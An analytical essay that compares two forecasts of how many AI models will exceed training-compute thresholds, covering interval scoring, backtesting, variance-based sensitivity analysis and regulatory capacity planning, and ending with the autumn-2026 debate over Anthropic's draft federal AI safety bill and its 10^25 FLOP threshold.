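The projection covers only models that would qualify for the Notable Models dataset and have a compute estimate. In May 2025, 84 of the 324 or more models that Epoch AI thought likely to be above 10^23 FLOP met both conditions. The notability criteria excluded about half, and almost half of the rest had no compute estimate. The full count was therefore at least 3.9 times the count that the forecast is designed to project.

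At the time, 10^23 FLOP was 3.7 orders of magnitude below the largest known run. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP will be 3.3 orders of magnitude below the largest run by 2030. If selection works the same way then, the 235 projected models would correspond to about 900 in total. This rough extrapolation is larger than the aggressive scenario's 528, and none of the inputs Epoch varied accounts for the difference.

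Missing compute estimates also affect the growth rate. The number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year since 2010, and the number with known compute by 18%. Extending both trends gives 88 notable base models in 2025, 61 of them with known compute, and 155 in 2030, 140 of them with known compute. Epoch AI's conclusion that including the models without estimates would make little difference therefore depends on the share with known compute rising from 69% to 90%, even though leading developers are disclosing less. By 2032, the same trends would give more models with known compute than notable models in total. If the share stayed at 69%, 107 models would have known compute in 2030, not 140.

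Epoch has since changed its criteria for notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* documentation as of June 2026, a model needs more than 5,000 citations to qualify as highly cited, up from 1,000. To qualify by cost, it must cost at least $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. If every developer pays the same price for compute, a model trained with less than 1% of the largest run's compute no longer qualifies by cost. If the largest run used 2×10^29 FLOP, models below 2×10^27 FLOP would be excluded unless they qualified through their performance, users or influence.

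A later count from the dataset is therefore not directly comparable with the 2025 projection unless an analyst applies the old criteria to the newer records. Epoch AI's *Records* lists 3,731 models in the wider database, of which 1,128 are notable and 521 were or may have been trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. The earlier figure of 324 used the stricter test of "likely" rather than "may have been", so the increase is partly due to the change in definition.

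### Comparing the two forecasts

Epoch AI's "by 2027" means by the start of 2027, whereas Kumar and Manning count models up to the end of the year. Kumar and Manning's 90% range of 27 to 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2027 is therefore comparable to Epoch's median of 80 for the start of 2028.

The 47 in the table is Kumar and Manning's published median. The other figures in their column come from the formula (1/s) × ln(L/T) with their median inputs. The last two rows extend the calculation a year beyond their forecast.

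| End of | Threshold (FLOP) | Budget method | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^26 | 8 | 10 |
| 2026 | 10^26 | 25 | About 30 |
| 2027 | 10^26 | 47 | 80 |
| 2029 | 10^26 | 125 | 235 |
| 2029 | 10^27 | 58 | Over 100 |

The forecasts nearly agree for the first two years. By the end of 2027, Epoch's median is at the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% range, and by the end of 2029 it is almost twice the budget method's count.

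They make similar assumptions about how concentrated training is. If all models together use five times as much compute as the largest run, the largest run's share is 20%, close to Kumar and Manning's median of about 16%. They differ in the size of the largest run and the number of medium-sized models.

The budget method forecasts 24 new models above 10^26 FLOP during 2027, compared with about 50 in Epoch's median scenario. On a steady path to $200 billion, the largest run reaches about 2×10^28 FLOP by the end of that year, roughly four times the largest run in the budget method. Using this larger run in the budget formula would add ln 4 / 0.158, or about 9 models, raising the forecast from 24 to 33.

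The shape of the distribution accounts for most of the other 17. With a gradient of 1, the budget method puts about 15 models a year into every order of magnitude below the largest run. Epoch's median scenario puts only about 8 into the first order of magnitude in 2027. The remaining 42 lie between 10^26 and 2×10^27 FLOP, a density of about 32 models per order of magnitude. Epoch's count is therefore limited while the threshold is near the largest run, but rises much faster once the threshold is in the denser middle of the distribution.

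The 2023 data give Epoch's shape some support, because more models lay near the bottom of the top size class than Kumar and Manning's rule implies. But one year is weak evidence, and the shape has varied a lot between years.

The methods also differ when the threshold is far below the largest run. In Epoch's simulation, the number of new models above a threshold can't exceed the total, M, so once nearly all models are above the threshold, yearly additions grow only as fast as M. The budget method has no such limit, so its yearly additions keep rising by about 9 for each fourfold increase in the largest run, even if there aren't enough developers to train the models.

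The close agreement for 2025 and 2026 only weakly confirms either forecast, because both use the Notable Models dataset. Suppose that the logarithm of each forecast has an error from the shared data, with standard deviation σₛ, and a separate error from its own method, with standard deviation σᵤ. The variance of the difference between the forecasts is then 2σᵤ². The shared error cancels, so even perfect agreement would give no information about its size. For example, if the dataset misses half of the models above 10^26 FLOP, both forecasts will tend to be too low.

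The disagreement is more informative because it shows how much the choice of method can matter. The two forecasts' counts of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2029 differ by a factor of 1.9. If we treat these counts as two draws from a lognormal distribution, the choice of method alone adds a base-10 log standard deviation of about 0.19, or a factor of 2.1 either way at 90% coverage. Two forecasts are far too few to estimate this uncertainty well, but neither forecast's published band includes it.

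## Testing whether the bands can be trusted

An analyst can test a forecast's bands by comparing them with the counts that later occurred. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the bands, which should be about 90% for 90% bands. A fair test also has to account for the bands' width, because useless bands can have good coverage. A band from zero to a million models always contains the outcome, and a forecaster could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving that band nine times out of ten and a band that cannot contain the outcome the tenth time.

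### The interval score

The interval score combines coverage and width in one number, and lower is better. For a band from l to u with intended coverage 1 − α, and an outcome y,

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The first term is the band's width. The other two penalise a miss in proportion to its distance from the band. For a 90% band, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 points for each model by which the count falls above or below the band.

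Kumar and Manning's band for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 is 103 to 306. An invented band of 130 to 210 serves as a comparison. If the count is 165, both bands contain it and each scores its width, 203 and 80, so the narrower band has the better (lower) score. If the count is 240, the wide band still scores 203, but the narrow one misses by 30 and scores 80 + 20 × 30 = 680.

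Forecasters get the best expected score under this penalty by giving the 5th and 95th percentiles they really believe in. Raising u by one model always adds 1 to the score and subtracts 20 whenever the outcome lies above u, so it lowers the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

If forecasts are scored in numbers of models, the average score depends mostly on the largest counts. Scoring the logarithm of the count avoids this. If some counts are zero, the analyst can first add 1 to every count. To interpret a score, the analyst also needs the score of a second forecast of the same outcomes, which can be as simple as assuming that developers will release as many large models as last year.

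### The check on 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023 and compared its bands with the recorded counts. Twelve comparisons use fixed thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and another twelve count the models within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest run. All 24 recorded counts fell inside the 90% bands. This is much weaker evidence that the bands for future years will hold than Kumar and Manning suggest by calling it "considerable evidence".

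The main problem is that the simulation's input ranges come from 2017 to 2023 data, which include all four test years. Kumar and Manning set the upper limit on the largest run's share of compute at 50% to accommodate GPT-3, which took 46% of the total in 2020. They based the lower limit on the 15% share of Google's Minerva in 2022, then extended it to 5%. They excluded 2018, when one model took about 78%, as an outlier. Excluding an unusual year is reasonable when choosing inputs, but a forecaster can't discard one after its result has fallen outside a band.

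The medians also fit suspiciously well. The fixed thresholds give eight comparisons, excluding cells where both the band and the count are zero, and the observed count equals the median exactly in four of them. In one of those four, the count is 54 and the band is 36 to 128. The medians of real forecasts with bands that wide would rarely match the counts so closely, but those of a simulation tuned to the same years might.

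Four of the 24 cells have a band of 0 to 0 and an observed count of 0. At least one of these bands was almost certain to contain the observed count. GPT-3 used 3×10^23 FLOP, 46% of the 2020 total, so the total was about 6.5×10^23. Even a model that used all of it would have stayed below 10^24.

The other cells aren't independent. The counts for fixed thresholds are cumulative, so 29 of the 54 models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023 had already been counted a year earlier. Every model above 10^24 is also above 10^23, and every model within half an order of magnitude of the largest run is also within one. The results for these relative thresholds show the dependence, with all three observed counts below their medians in 2020 and none below from 2021 to 2023.

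If the 24 bands were independent and each had a true coverage of 90%, all of them would contain the actual outcome only about 8% of the time (0.9^24), and two or three misses would be expected. A perfect record would then suggest, if anything, that the bands were too wide. If the bands are dependent, a perfect record is more likely and is weaker evidence about their coverage. For example, if the check amounts to four independent outcomes, one for each year, bands with a true coverage of 90% would pass 66% of the time, and bands with a true coverage of 70% would still pass 24% of the time.

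Several of the observed counts were also close to the edge of their bands.

| What the cell counts | Observed | Median | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP, end of 2021 | 3 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, end of 2021 | 9 | 13 | 8 to 27 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2023 | 4 | 4 | 0 to 5 |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run, 2020 | 7 | 12 | 5 to 24 |

One late entry, or one upward revision, would push the 2021 count above 10^24 out of its band.

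The check also used a slightly different simulation from the forecast. For 2020 to 2023, Kumar and Manning drew the largest run's share from a uniform distribution between 5% and 50%, but for 2025 to 2028 they used a lognormal distribution, which favours smaller shares. If they had used the uniform distribution for the forecast too, their median for 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would be 137 instead of 165. Past data can't test the growth rate of 4.1 times a year or the falling share of compute used for training, because both are assumptions about later years.

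#### The count for 2024

The count for 2024 is a better test, because Kumar and Manning left that year out of the data they fitted. Their simulation gives a median of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and a band of 18 to 27, and the recorded count was 24. However, they made the match somewhat easier by setting the year's largest model to the recorded size of GPT-4o.

Even a fully independent success in 2024 would be weak evidence about the 2028 forecast, because versions of the forecast that nearly agree for 2024 can differ widely for 2028. In one alternative version, Kumar and Manning give small models more compute by drawing the gradient k from 0.5 to 0.7. Its 2024 median is 19, only four models away from the main forecast's, and its band of 15 to 23 misses the actual count by one model. Its 2028 median is 359, which is almost 200 models higher than the main forecast's and more than twice as large.

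### The test on withheld data

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by withholding later data. It fitted its trends to models released through 2022, predicted the number of new models in 2024, and compared the prediction with the actual number. It then repeated the test using data through 2019. The average error across four high compute thresholds was 5 models for the two-year forecast and 8.5 for the five-year forecast.

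The longer test is demanding because its data stop before GPT-3 and the rapid scaling of language models that followed. An average error of 8.5 models is respectable for a trend fitted that early, and Epoch AI takes it as some assurance that its projections to 2030 are in the right range.

But the test covers a simplified version of the model. Epoch AI extrapolated the average trend in training compute instead of deriving it from hardware investment and the distribution of compute over models. The test therefore can't show whether the scenarios' investment paths are realistic.

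It also reports how far the central predictions were off, but not how often the 80% bands contained the outcome. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, an average error of 5 models would imply a 90% band of about 10 models either way, and an average error of 8.5 would imply about 17. By Kumar and Manning's figures, developers added 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so an error of 10 would be half that year's total. Averaging over thresholds may hide larger relative errors at the highest thresholds, where there are few models.

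Both horizons end in 2024, so anything peculiar to that year, including its incomplete records, affects both results. The test also covers only new models in a single year, so it doesn't show how errors build up in a cumulative count. For example, if a forecast is 5 models too low every year, the total is 25 too low after five years.

### What a sound test needs

A test that could support a claim about coverage would have five steps.

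1. Take the database as it stood on a cutoff date, such as the end of 2022.
2. Choose every input range and distribution from that copy alone, and run the full simulation, including the parts that rely on judgement.
3. Record the bands for each later year before looking at the outcomes.
4. Count the outcomes under the definition the forecast used, with the same rules for notability, fine-tuned versions and which operations belong in the total.
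5. Repeat this for several cutoff dates, and score the results against a simple baseline.

Filtering today's database by release date cannot replace a copy saved at the cutoff, because it lets later knowledge into the forecast. Some 2019 models are in the database only because their papers reached a thousand citations years later, so a forecaster working in 2019 would not have found them there. Analysts may also have revised a model's compute estimate after the cutoff, or taken it from a benchmark curve fitted to later models.

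Epoch AI has at least one old copy of its own data, which it used to study reporting delays. DataHub has a public copy dated 19 March 2026, and its file of frontier models includes the dates when each record was created and last changed. An analyst could use the creation dates to remove late entries, but could not recover the earlier values of changed records from this file. The March 2026 copy will be more useful as the starting point of a future test.

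The count for a recent year keeps rising as late entries arrive. The analyst can score each year's forecast after the same delay, say two years, or use successive copies of the dataset to estimate how much a year's count usually grows. That growth may change, because Epoch AI now runs a weekly automated search that could find new models sooner than its earlier methods did.

Revised estimates can move a model across the threshold long after its release. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP. Its newer table, which covers benchmarked models released up to June 2026, puts the figure at 3.8×10^26, almost six times as much and well above California's threshold of 10^26. The older list had two models above that threshold, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Grok-3's estimate fell from 4.6×10^26 to 3.5×10^26 but stayed above it. Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26 on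 the older list, has no estimate in the newer table.

### The forecasts for the end of 2025

The latest published count is from June 2025, so any score for the end of that year must rely on partial evidence.

Kumar and Manning's band for 10^25 FLOP is 32 to 64, with a median of 45. Epoch AI's list already had 33 models in June 2025, and adding two a month for the rest of the year gives 45. This match is weak evidence for the forecast because the June count is uncertain. With borderline models and shared errors included, the count is about 30, with a 90% range of 19 to 41.

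To compare the forecast band with an uncertain count, the analyst gives each possible count a probability and adds up the probabilities for counts from 32 to 64. If the June count is roughly normal and new models arrive at random at an average of two a month, the total for the end of 2025 has a 90% range of about 30 to 55 and about a 92% chance of falling inside the band. That chance drops to 75% at one new model a month and to 89% at four. Epoch AI's newer table doesn't establish which pace is right. Among models released in the second half of 2025, it has estimates above 10^25 for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, all rated Speculative.

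For 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's band is 3 to 11 models, with a median of 7. The newer table has estimates above that threshold for at least three models released by the end of 2025: Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Counting each model as simply above or below the threshold would put the outcome at the band's lower edge.

With the usual error ranges for Epoch AI's accuracy labels, the chance that training compute was above 10^26 is 83% for GPT-4.5, 81% for Grok-3 and 78% for Grok 4. It is 42% for GPT-5, whose estimate is 6.6×10^25. The table has no estimate for seven other main releases of 2025 from leading developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and GPT-5.1 and 5.2. Some of these may share a training run with an earlier model, in which case they don't add to the count. The count therefore depends on the chance that each one is a separate run above 10^26.

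| Chance for each of the seven | Expected count | Chance the count is 3 to 11 | Chance the count is 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 83% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 5.6 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 7.7 | Over 99% | 11% |

If the three rows are equally likely, the band has about a 94% chance of containing the true count. Averaging the interval score over the possible counts in the same way gives an expected score of 12.1 in the first row and 8.4 in the second. If the count were certain to fall inside the band, the score would be 8, the band's width. The calculation includes only 11 candidates, so it can't produce a count above the band, but unannounced runs or runs by developers outside the leading group could push the true count above it.

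Epoch AI's central figure of about 10 models for the same date looks too high, since almost all of the candidates would have to be separate runs above the threshold. Its report doesn't state a range for that date in the text, so there is no band to score. The report also mentions a staff forecast from July 2024, with an average 90th percentile of 25 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026. The true count was almost certainly lower, but a well-chosen 90th percentile should exceed the true count nine times out of ten, so one success doesn't show that this one was well chosen.

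Kumar and Manning's band for 2025 is 0 to 0 models above 10^27 FLOP. No known run contradicts this, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Grok 4, used half that much compute. Taken literally, the estimate's Speculative label would still leave a 37% chance that Grok 4 exceeded the threshold. That is probably far too high for a developer whose hardware is partly known, but even a count of zero can be uncertain.

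The bands for the end of 2025 therefore probably contained the actual counts at both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, which mildly supports forecasts one year ahead. The support is only mild because the two counts share models and compute estimates, so they are closer to one success than two, and because a band with only 70% coverage would also contain the actual count most of the time.

### The forecasts for the end of 2026

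Kumar and Manning forecast 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP and 12 to 38 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. At two new models a month, the count above 10^25 would reach 69 by then, which is inside the band. But that pace dates from 2024, and some large recent models are very close to the threshold. Epoch AI's newer table lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, at 9.7×10^24 FLOP with a confidence rating of Likely, so its chance of being above 10^25 is about even.

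The bands can't be judged at 10^26 because too many compute figures are undisclosed. The table has no figure for the seven releases of 2025 or for ten main releases of the first half of 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Grok 4.20 and 4.3, and Meta's Muse Spark. If all 17 were separate training runs above 10^26, the count would reach 20 by June 2026. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each did one new run of that size and built their other releases on it, and xAI built its releases on Grok 4, the count would be only 7.

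The higher figure is already inside Kumar and Manning's band, while the lower one would reach it only with five more models in six months. Even with narrower error bars on compute, the analyst couldn't resolve this without knowing which releases came from a new training run. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 within five months, and the table doesn't show whether they are three runs or one.

Even an exact count for 2026 would do little to show which forecast is better, because Kumar and Manning's median of 24 is close to Epoch AI's median of about 30. The two medians for the end of 2027 are far enough apart that a count could favour one forecast, if developers disclose enough to make counting possible.

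## Reporting the band and saying what it leaves out

The ends of a band show how uncertain a forecast is, but not how much each source of uncertainty contributes to the band's width. An analyst needs that breakdown to narrow the band or to warn readers about it.

### Splitting the variance

The *law of total variance* separates the sources. For a count N and an uncertain input X,

Var(N) = E[Var(N | X)] + Var(E[N | X]).

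E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the average variance that remains in the count when X is fixed. The second is the variance of the expected count as X changes. The analyst can apply the same rule to the first term to separate out another input's contribution, and repeat this until only the variance due to chance remains.

In this example with invented numbers, an analyst forecasts how many new models will exceed a threshold next year. Two credible methods give expected counts of 30 and 50. Slow growth would multiply the expected count by 0.8, and fast growth by 1.2. A shared error in the compute estimates multiplies it by 0.9 or 1.1. Each of these three sources of uncertainty has two equally likely alternatives, and the sources are independent of one another. Given the resulting expected count, the number of releases follows a Poisson distribution,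 a standard model for counts of independent events, whose variance equals its mean.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | 10² | 100 | 44% |
| Growth trend | (6² + 10²) / 2 | 68 | 30% |
| Chance in releases | Average expected count | 40 | 18% |
| Errors in compute estimates | 0.1² × (24² + 36² + 40² + 60²) / 4 | 18 | 8% |
| Total | | 226 | 100% |

The standard deviation is 15 models. An analyst who ran only the first method would get 8.7, because that method omits the largest source of variance. Perfect data on every model's compute would remove only 8% of the variance, and no data would remove the part due to chance.

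Uncertainties combine by adding their variances, not their widths. If the analyst learned which method was right, the variance would fall by 44% on average, but the band would narrow by only about a quarter.

In a full simulation, the analyst can separate the variance due to chance from the variance due to uncertain inputs by using two loops. The outer loop draws a set of inputs, perhaps 500 times, and the inner loop simulates the year's releases 100 times for each set. The average of the variances within the sets estimates the variance due to chance. To estimate the variance due to the inputs, the analyst takes the variance of the 500 set averages and subtracts a hundredth of the chance variance, because that much noise remains in each average of 100 simulations.

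The shares depend slightly on the order of the split. Taking the growth trend first gives 64 for growth and 104 for method, instead of 68 and 100. The difference of 4 is an *interaction*, which means that fast growth adds more models under the second method than under the first.

### Why changing one input at a time can mislead

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and holds the rest at their central values. Epoch AI ranked its inputs this way. The method is easy to explain, but it misses interactions between inputs, which can be large when a threshold is close to the compute of the largest training run.

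Suppose the expected number of models above a very high threshold depends on growth and on how many developers train models with nearly as much compute as the largest run. The numbers in this example are also invented.

| | Few developers near the top | Many developers near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 0 | 0 |
| Fast growth | 4 | 20 |

Compared with a forecast that assumes slow growth and few developers, faster growth alone adds 4 models, and changing both inputs adds 20. More developers alone add none, because under slow growth even the largest run stays below the threshold. An analyst who changed only one input at a time would wrongly conclude that the number of developers doesn't matter.

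*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* covers all the combinations. It gives each input Xᵢ two numbers, known as Sobol indices:

Sᵢ = Var(E[N | Xᵢ]) / Var(N)

Tᵢ = E[Var(N | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(N).

Sᵢ is the share of variance that input i explains alone, and Tᵢ also includes its interactions with other inputs. If the four cells are equally likely, the variance of the expected count is 68. Growth alone explains 36, the number of developers alone explains 16, and their interaction explains the remaining 16. The number of developers therefore has an S of 24% and a T of 47%, although the one-at-a-time test showed no effect from it.

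To estimate the indices by simulation, the analyst draws two independent tables of inputs, A and B, with K rows each. For each input i, they copy A and replace column i with the column from B. If f is the simulated count,

Tᵢ ≈ Σ (f(A) − f(A with column i from B))² / (2K × Var(f)).

With six inputs and 1,000 rows, estimating every S and T takes 8,000 runs. The analyst should use expected counts for f, or the same random numbers for both runs in a pair, so that random variation in the releases doesn't look like an effect of the input. The method assumes that the inputs are independent. If two are correlated, as investment and hardware price-performance are, the simplest solution is to replace both columns together and report one index for the pair.

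### What to state

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Median and named percentiles for each year and threshold | Ranges with different coverage aren't comparable. If the errors are lognormal, an 80% band of a factor of 2 either way is a 90% band of a factor of 2.4 |
| Cumulative or yearly count | In the budget method, a cumulative count of about 165 for 2028 includes only about 48 models released that year |
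| Population counted | Notable models, all public models and models covered by a law are different groups |
| Uncertainties inside the band and outside it | A narrow band may only mean that the analyst held an important input fixed |
| Scenarios, separate from probabilities | The central result of an extreme scenario isn't a percentile until someone gives the scenario a weight |
| Chance of exceeding a number that matters | A regulator wants to know whether the count will exceed its capacity |
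| Distribution of crossing dates | Hiring and lawmaking take time, so *when* can matter as much as *how many* |

Epoch AI is careful about most of these. It defines the population and separates the inputs that vary between scenarios from those that produce the 80% bands. The captions of its main graphs repeat the warning that the projections are likely to fall short of total counts as a threshold drops behind the frontier, so anyone who copies a graph with its caption also copies the warning. Epoch AI is less careful in the summary at the top of the page, which gives only the median path, from 10 models to over 200.

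Kumar and Manning's abstract gives 90% ranges but no medians for the fixed thresholds. It also calls the models "foundation models", although the simulation extrapolates from a dataset of notable models. Elsewhere, they list reasons why the count isn't the number of models a law covers. Some models came out before the EU's obligations began. The rules could also discourage developers from releasing models that would be covered, which extrapolating from past releases won't capture.

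Estimating when the count will reach n takes no extra simulation, because that date is the date of the nth crossing in each repetition. Kumar and Manning's published percentiles are enough for a rough estimate. The chance that the count above 10^25 FLOP has reached 117 is just over 5% at the end of 2026, 50% at the end of 2027 and about 88% at the end of 2028. The report should list the remaining 12% as "after 2028".

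### Ways readers misread a band

The 88% comes from fitting a lognormal curve separately to each half of the 2028 distribution, with a log standard deviation of 0.124 below the median and 0.163 above it. Symmetric error bars would misstate the chances of landing outside the range. Half the width of the range from 103 to 306 is about 102, so they would give 165 ± 102, or 63 to 267. Under the same fit, the chance of exceeding 267 is 10%, twice the 5% that a 90% range should leave on each side, and the chance of falling below 63 is less than 0.1%.

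Calling the band a confidence interval can lead readers to expect that more data will shrink its width towards zero. Writing "In 90% of simulated futures, the count is between..." avoids this problem.

A line through each year's 95th percentile usually isn't one simulated future, even though it looks like a fast-growth scenario, because different futures may be near the top in different years. The chance of exceeding the line at least once in four years can be anywhere from 5% to 20%, depending on how closely the yearly counts move together. Plotting a few complete simulated paths over the band makes this visible.

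Adding the 95th percentiles of independent years overstates the 95th percentile of their total. Suppose the number of new models in each of four independent years is normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 8. The 95th percentile for one year is about 43, and adding all four gives about 173, but the 95th percentile of the total is about 146. The total has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding 173.

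A steady median can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Kumar and Manning's median for new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays between 14 and 16 a year, but the 90% range is 6 to 35.

For rare crossings, the report should state the chance of at least one, because the median can be zero even when a crossing is possible. If the number of crossings follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5, the median is 0, but the chance of at least one is 39%. Even a 90% band of 0 to 0 allows almost a 5% chance.

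Unrounded endpoints suggest more precision than the simulation has. The upper end of 306 has a sampling error of about 8, and uncertainty about the input ranges is larger. "About 100 to 300" is precise enough for the text, but the unrounded percentiles should go in an appendix so others can score the forecast.

Readers also can't rely on the upper end of the band to cover whatever the forecast omits. Kumar and Manning suggest that the full interval partly allows for models missing from their dataset, because the true count may be closer to the 95th percentile. But the interval's width comes from other uncertainties. If the dataset missed a fifth of the models, the whole band would move up by a quarter, to about 129–383, and fast growth could still push the count towards the new upper end.

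### The published forecast in full

A bare estimate would be: "There will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028." A fuller statement of the same forecast might read:

> We expect developers to have released about 165 notable AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In 90% of simulated futures, the number is between about 100 and 300. The chance of more than 200 models is about 30%. The count is cumulative and worldwide, and covers models that would qualify for Epoch AI's Notable Models dataset. The range reflects uncertainty about growth in AI compute, the largest run's share of training compute, and how developers divide the rest. It does not separately account for errors in the compute estimates of individual models, models missing from the dataset, or the choice of forecasting method.

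| Bare estimate | Median | 90% prediction interval | Chance of more than 200 | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 165 | 103 to 306 | About 30% | Compute errors, missing models, choice of method |

### Planning for more than the median

Suppose a regulator must decide now how many models it will have the staff to oversee at the end of 2028. Each unit of unused capacity costs c₀, and each model it can't handle costs c₁. If capacity is q, adding one more unit is wasted with probability P(N ≤ q) and needed with probability P(N > q). The regulator should keep adding capacity until the expected waste equals the expected saving, which happens at

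P(N ≤ q) = c₁ / (c₁ + c₀).

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. With the curve fitted to Kumar and Manning's forecast, it gives:

| Cost of a shortage relative to idle capacity | Percentile to plan for | Capacity in models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 165 |
| 4 times | 80th | 226 |
| 9 times | 90th | 267 |
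| 19 times | 95th | 306 |

If a shortage of capacity costs a regulator four times as much per model as idle capacity, planning for 226 models instead of 165 lowers the total expected cost by 28%. The average shortage falls from 32 models to about 12, while average idle capacity rises from 16 to 57. A regulator that had only the estimate of 165 couldn't make this calculation.

The band leaves out uncertainties that affect the decision, such as the choice of method. At 10^26 FLOP, the disagreement between the two published methods suggested an extra log standard deviation of about 0.19 for the end of 2029. If the choice of method adds as much uncertainty here, the 80th percentile rises from 226 to about 268. That estimate rests on only two forecasts, so the regulator should use 268 to test its plan, not as a precise target.

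If the regulator can recruit and train people within a year, it can hire for the upper percentile of next year's forecast and revise the plan when new counts arrive. It would need to commit earlier to anything that takes longer, such as a budget set several years ahead.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026, American lawmakers and commentators argued about whether a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover too many companies. The AI developer Anthropic had shared a draft federal safety bill with a few congressional offices, and Politico reported on it on 16 October. The next day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

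Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

#### What the draft would do

The draft bill would require developers to test frontier models, publish their findings and have independent evaluators assess them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. These steps would apply only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or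 serious injury to more than 50 people.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so if Sacks is right about the draft's threshold, the federal threshold would be one-tenth of the states'.

Anthropic says the bill reflects the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework from June. That framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Startups that train one large model would therefore usually be exempt.

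The draft may not use the same definition. CNA doesn't give the draft's definition of a covered developer, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the financial test to the framework. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, thinks the draft "closely matches" the framework. The draft therefore probably includes a financial test, but these sources don't confirm it.

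#### The case for the bill

Anthropic argues that the government needs a way to stop dangerous deployments and that developers' assessments of their own models are not enough. The financial test is meant to limit the duties to very large developers. Anthropic also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and expects that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than a compute threshold.

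Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later answered four criticisms of the draft, none of them about the compute line. His answer on "risk thresholds" concerns the limits of $1 billion and 50 people. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his answers.

Many critics think the draft is too weak. Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable", but says its rulemaking provisions are "almost nonexistent" compared with those of the rival FRONTIER Act. If the agency couldn't change the compute threshold, the number of models above it would keep growing until Congress acted.

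#### What the count forecasts add

The forecasts support part of Sacks's argument, that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover many more models. Even the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for 2028, 103 models, is about three times the 33 on the June 2025 list. His comparison with the frontier is also plausible, because the largest run with a published estimate, Grok 4, is estimated at about 50 times the threshold, and newer undisclosed runs may be larger.

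Smaller companies can also afford to cross the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips costs about $14 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. If hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the cost falls to about $8 million after two years. A rule based only on compute could cover well-funded startups. But $14 million is 1.4% of the research spending in Anthropic's financial test, so most of those startups would be exempt under the framework.

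The forecasts count models, and one company may train dozens of them. To estimate how many developers a rule would cover, an analyst has to assign the models to companies. If each of N models independently comes from developer j with probability wⱼ, the expected number of developers with at least one model is

Σ (1 − (1 − wⱼ)^N).

Suppose, for illustration, that ten large developers each train 8% of the models and a hundred small ones each train 0.2%. All the large developers and 5% of the small ones pass the financial test.

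| Models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers with at least one | Developers that also pass the financial test |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 29 | 11 |
| 165 | 38 | 11 |
| 306 | 56 | 12 |

From the bottom of the forecast's range to the top, the number of models triples, the number of developers doubles, and the number of developers that pass both tests hardly changes. If the draft includes the financial test, a better forecast of the number of models would do little to show how many companies the draft covers. An analyst would need to forecast AI revenue and research spending instead, and more companies will pass the financial test if the industry keeps growing.

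Raising the fixed threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would delay the growth in covered models by roughly two years. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. The budget formula gives a similar count, 78, above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026.

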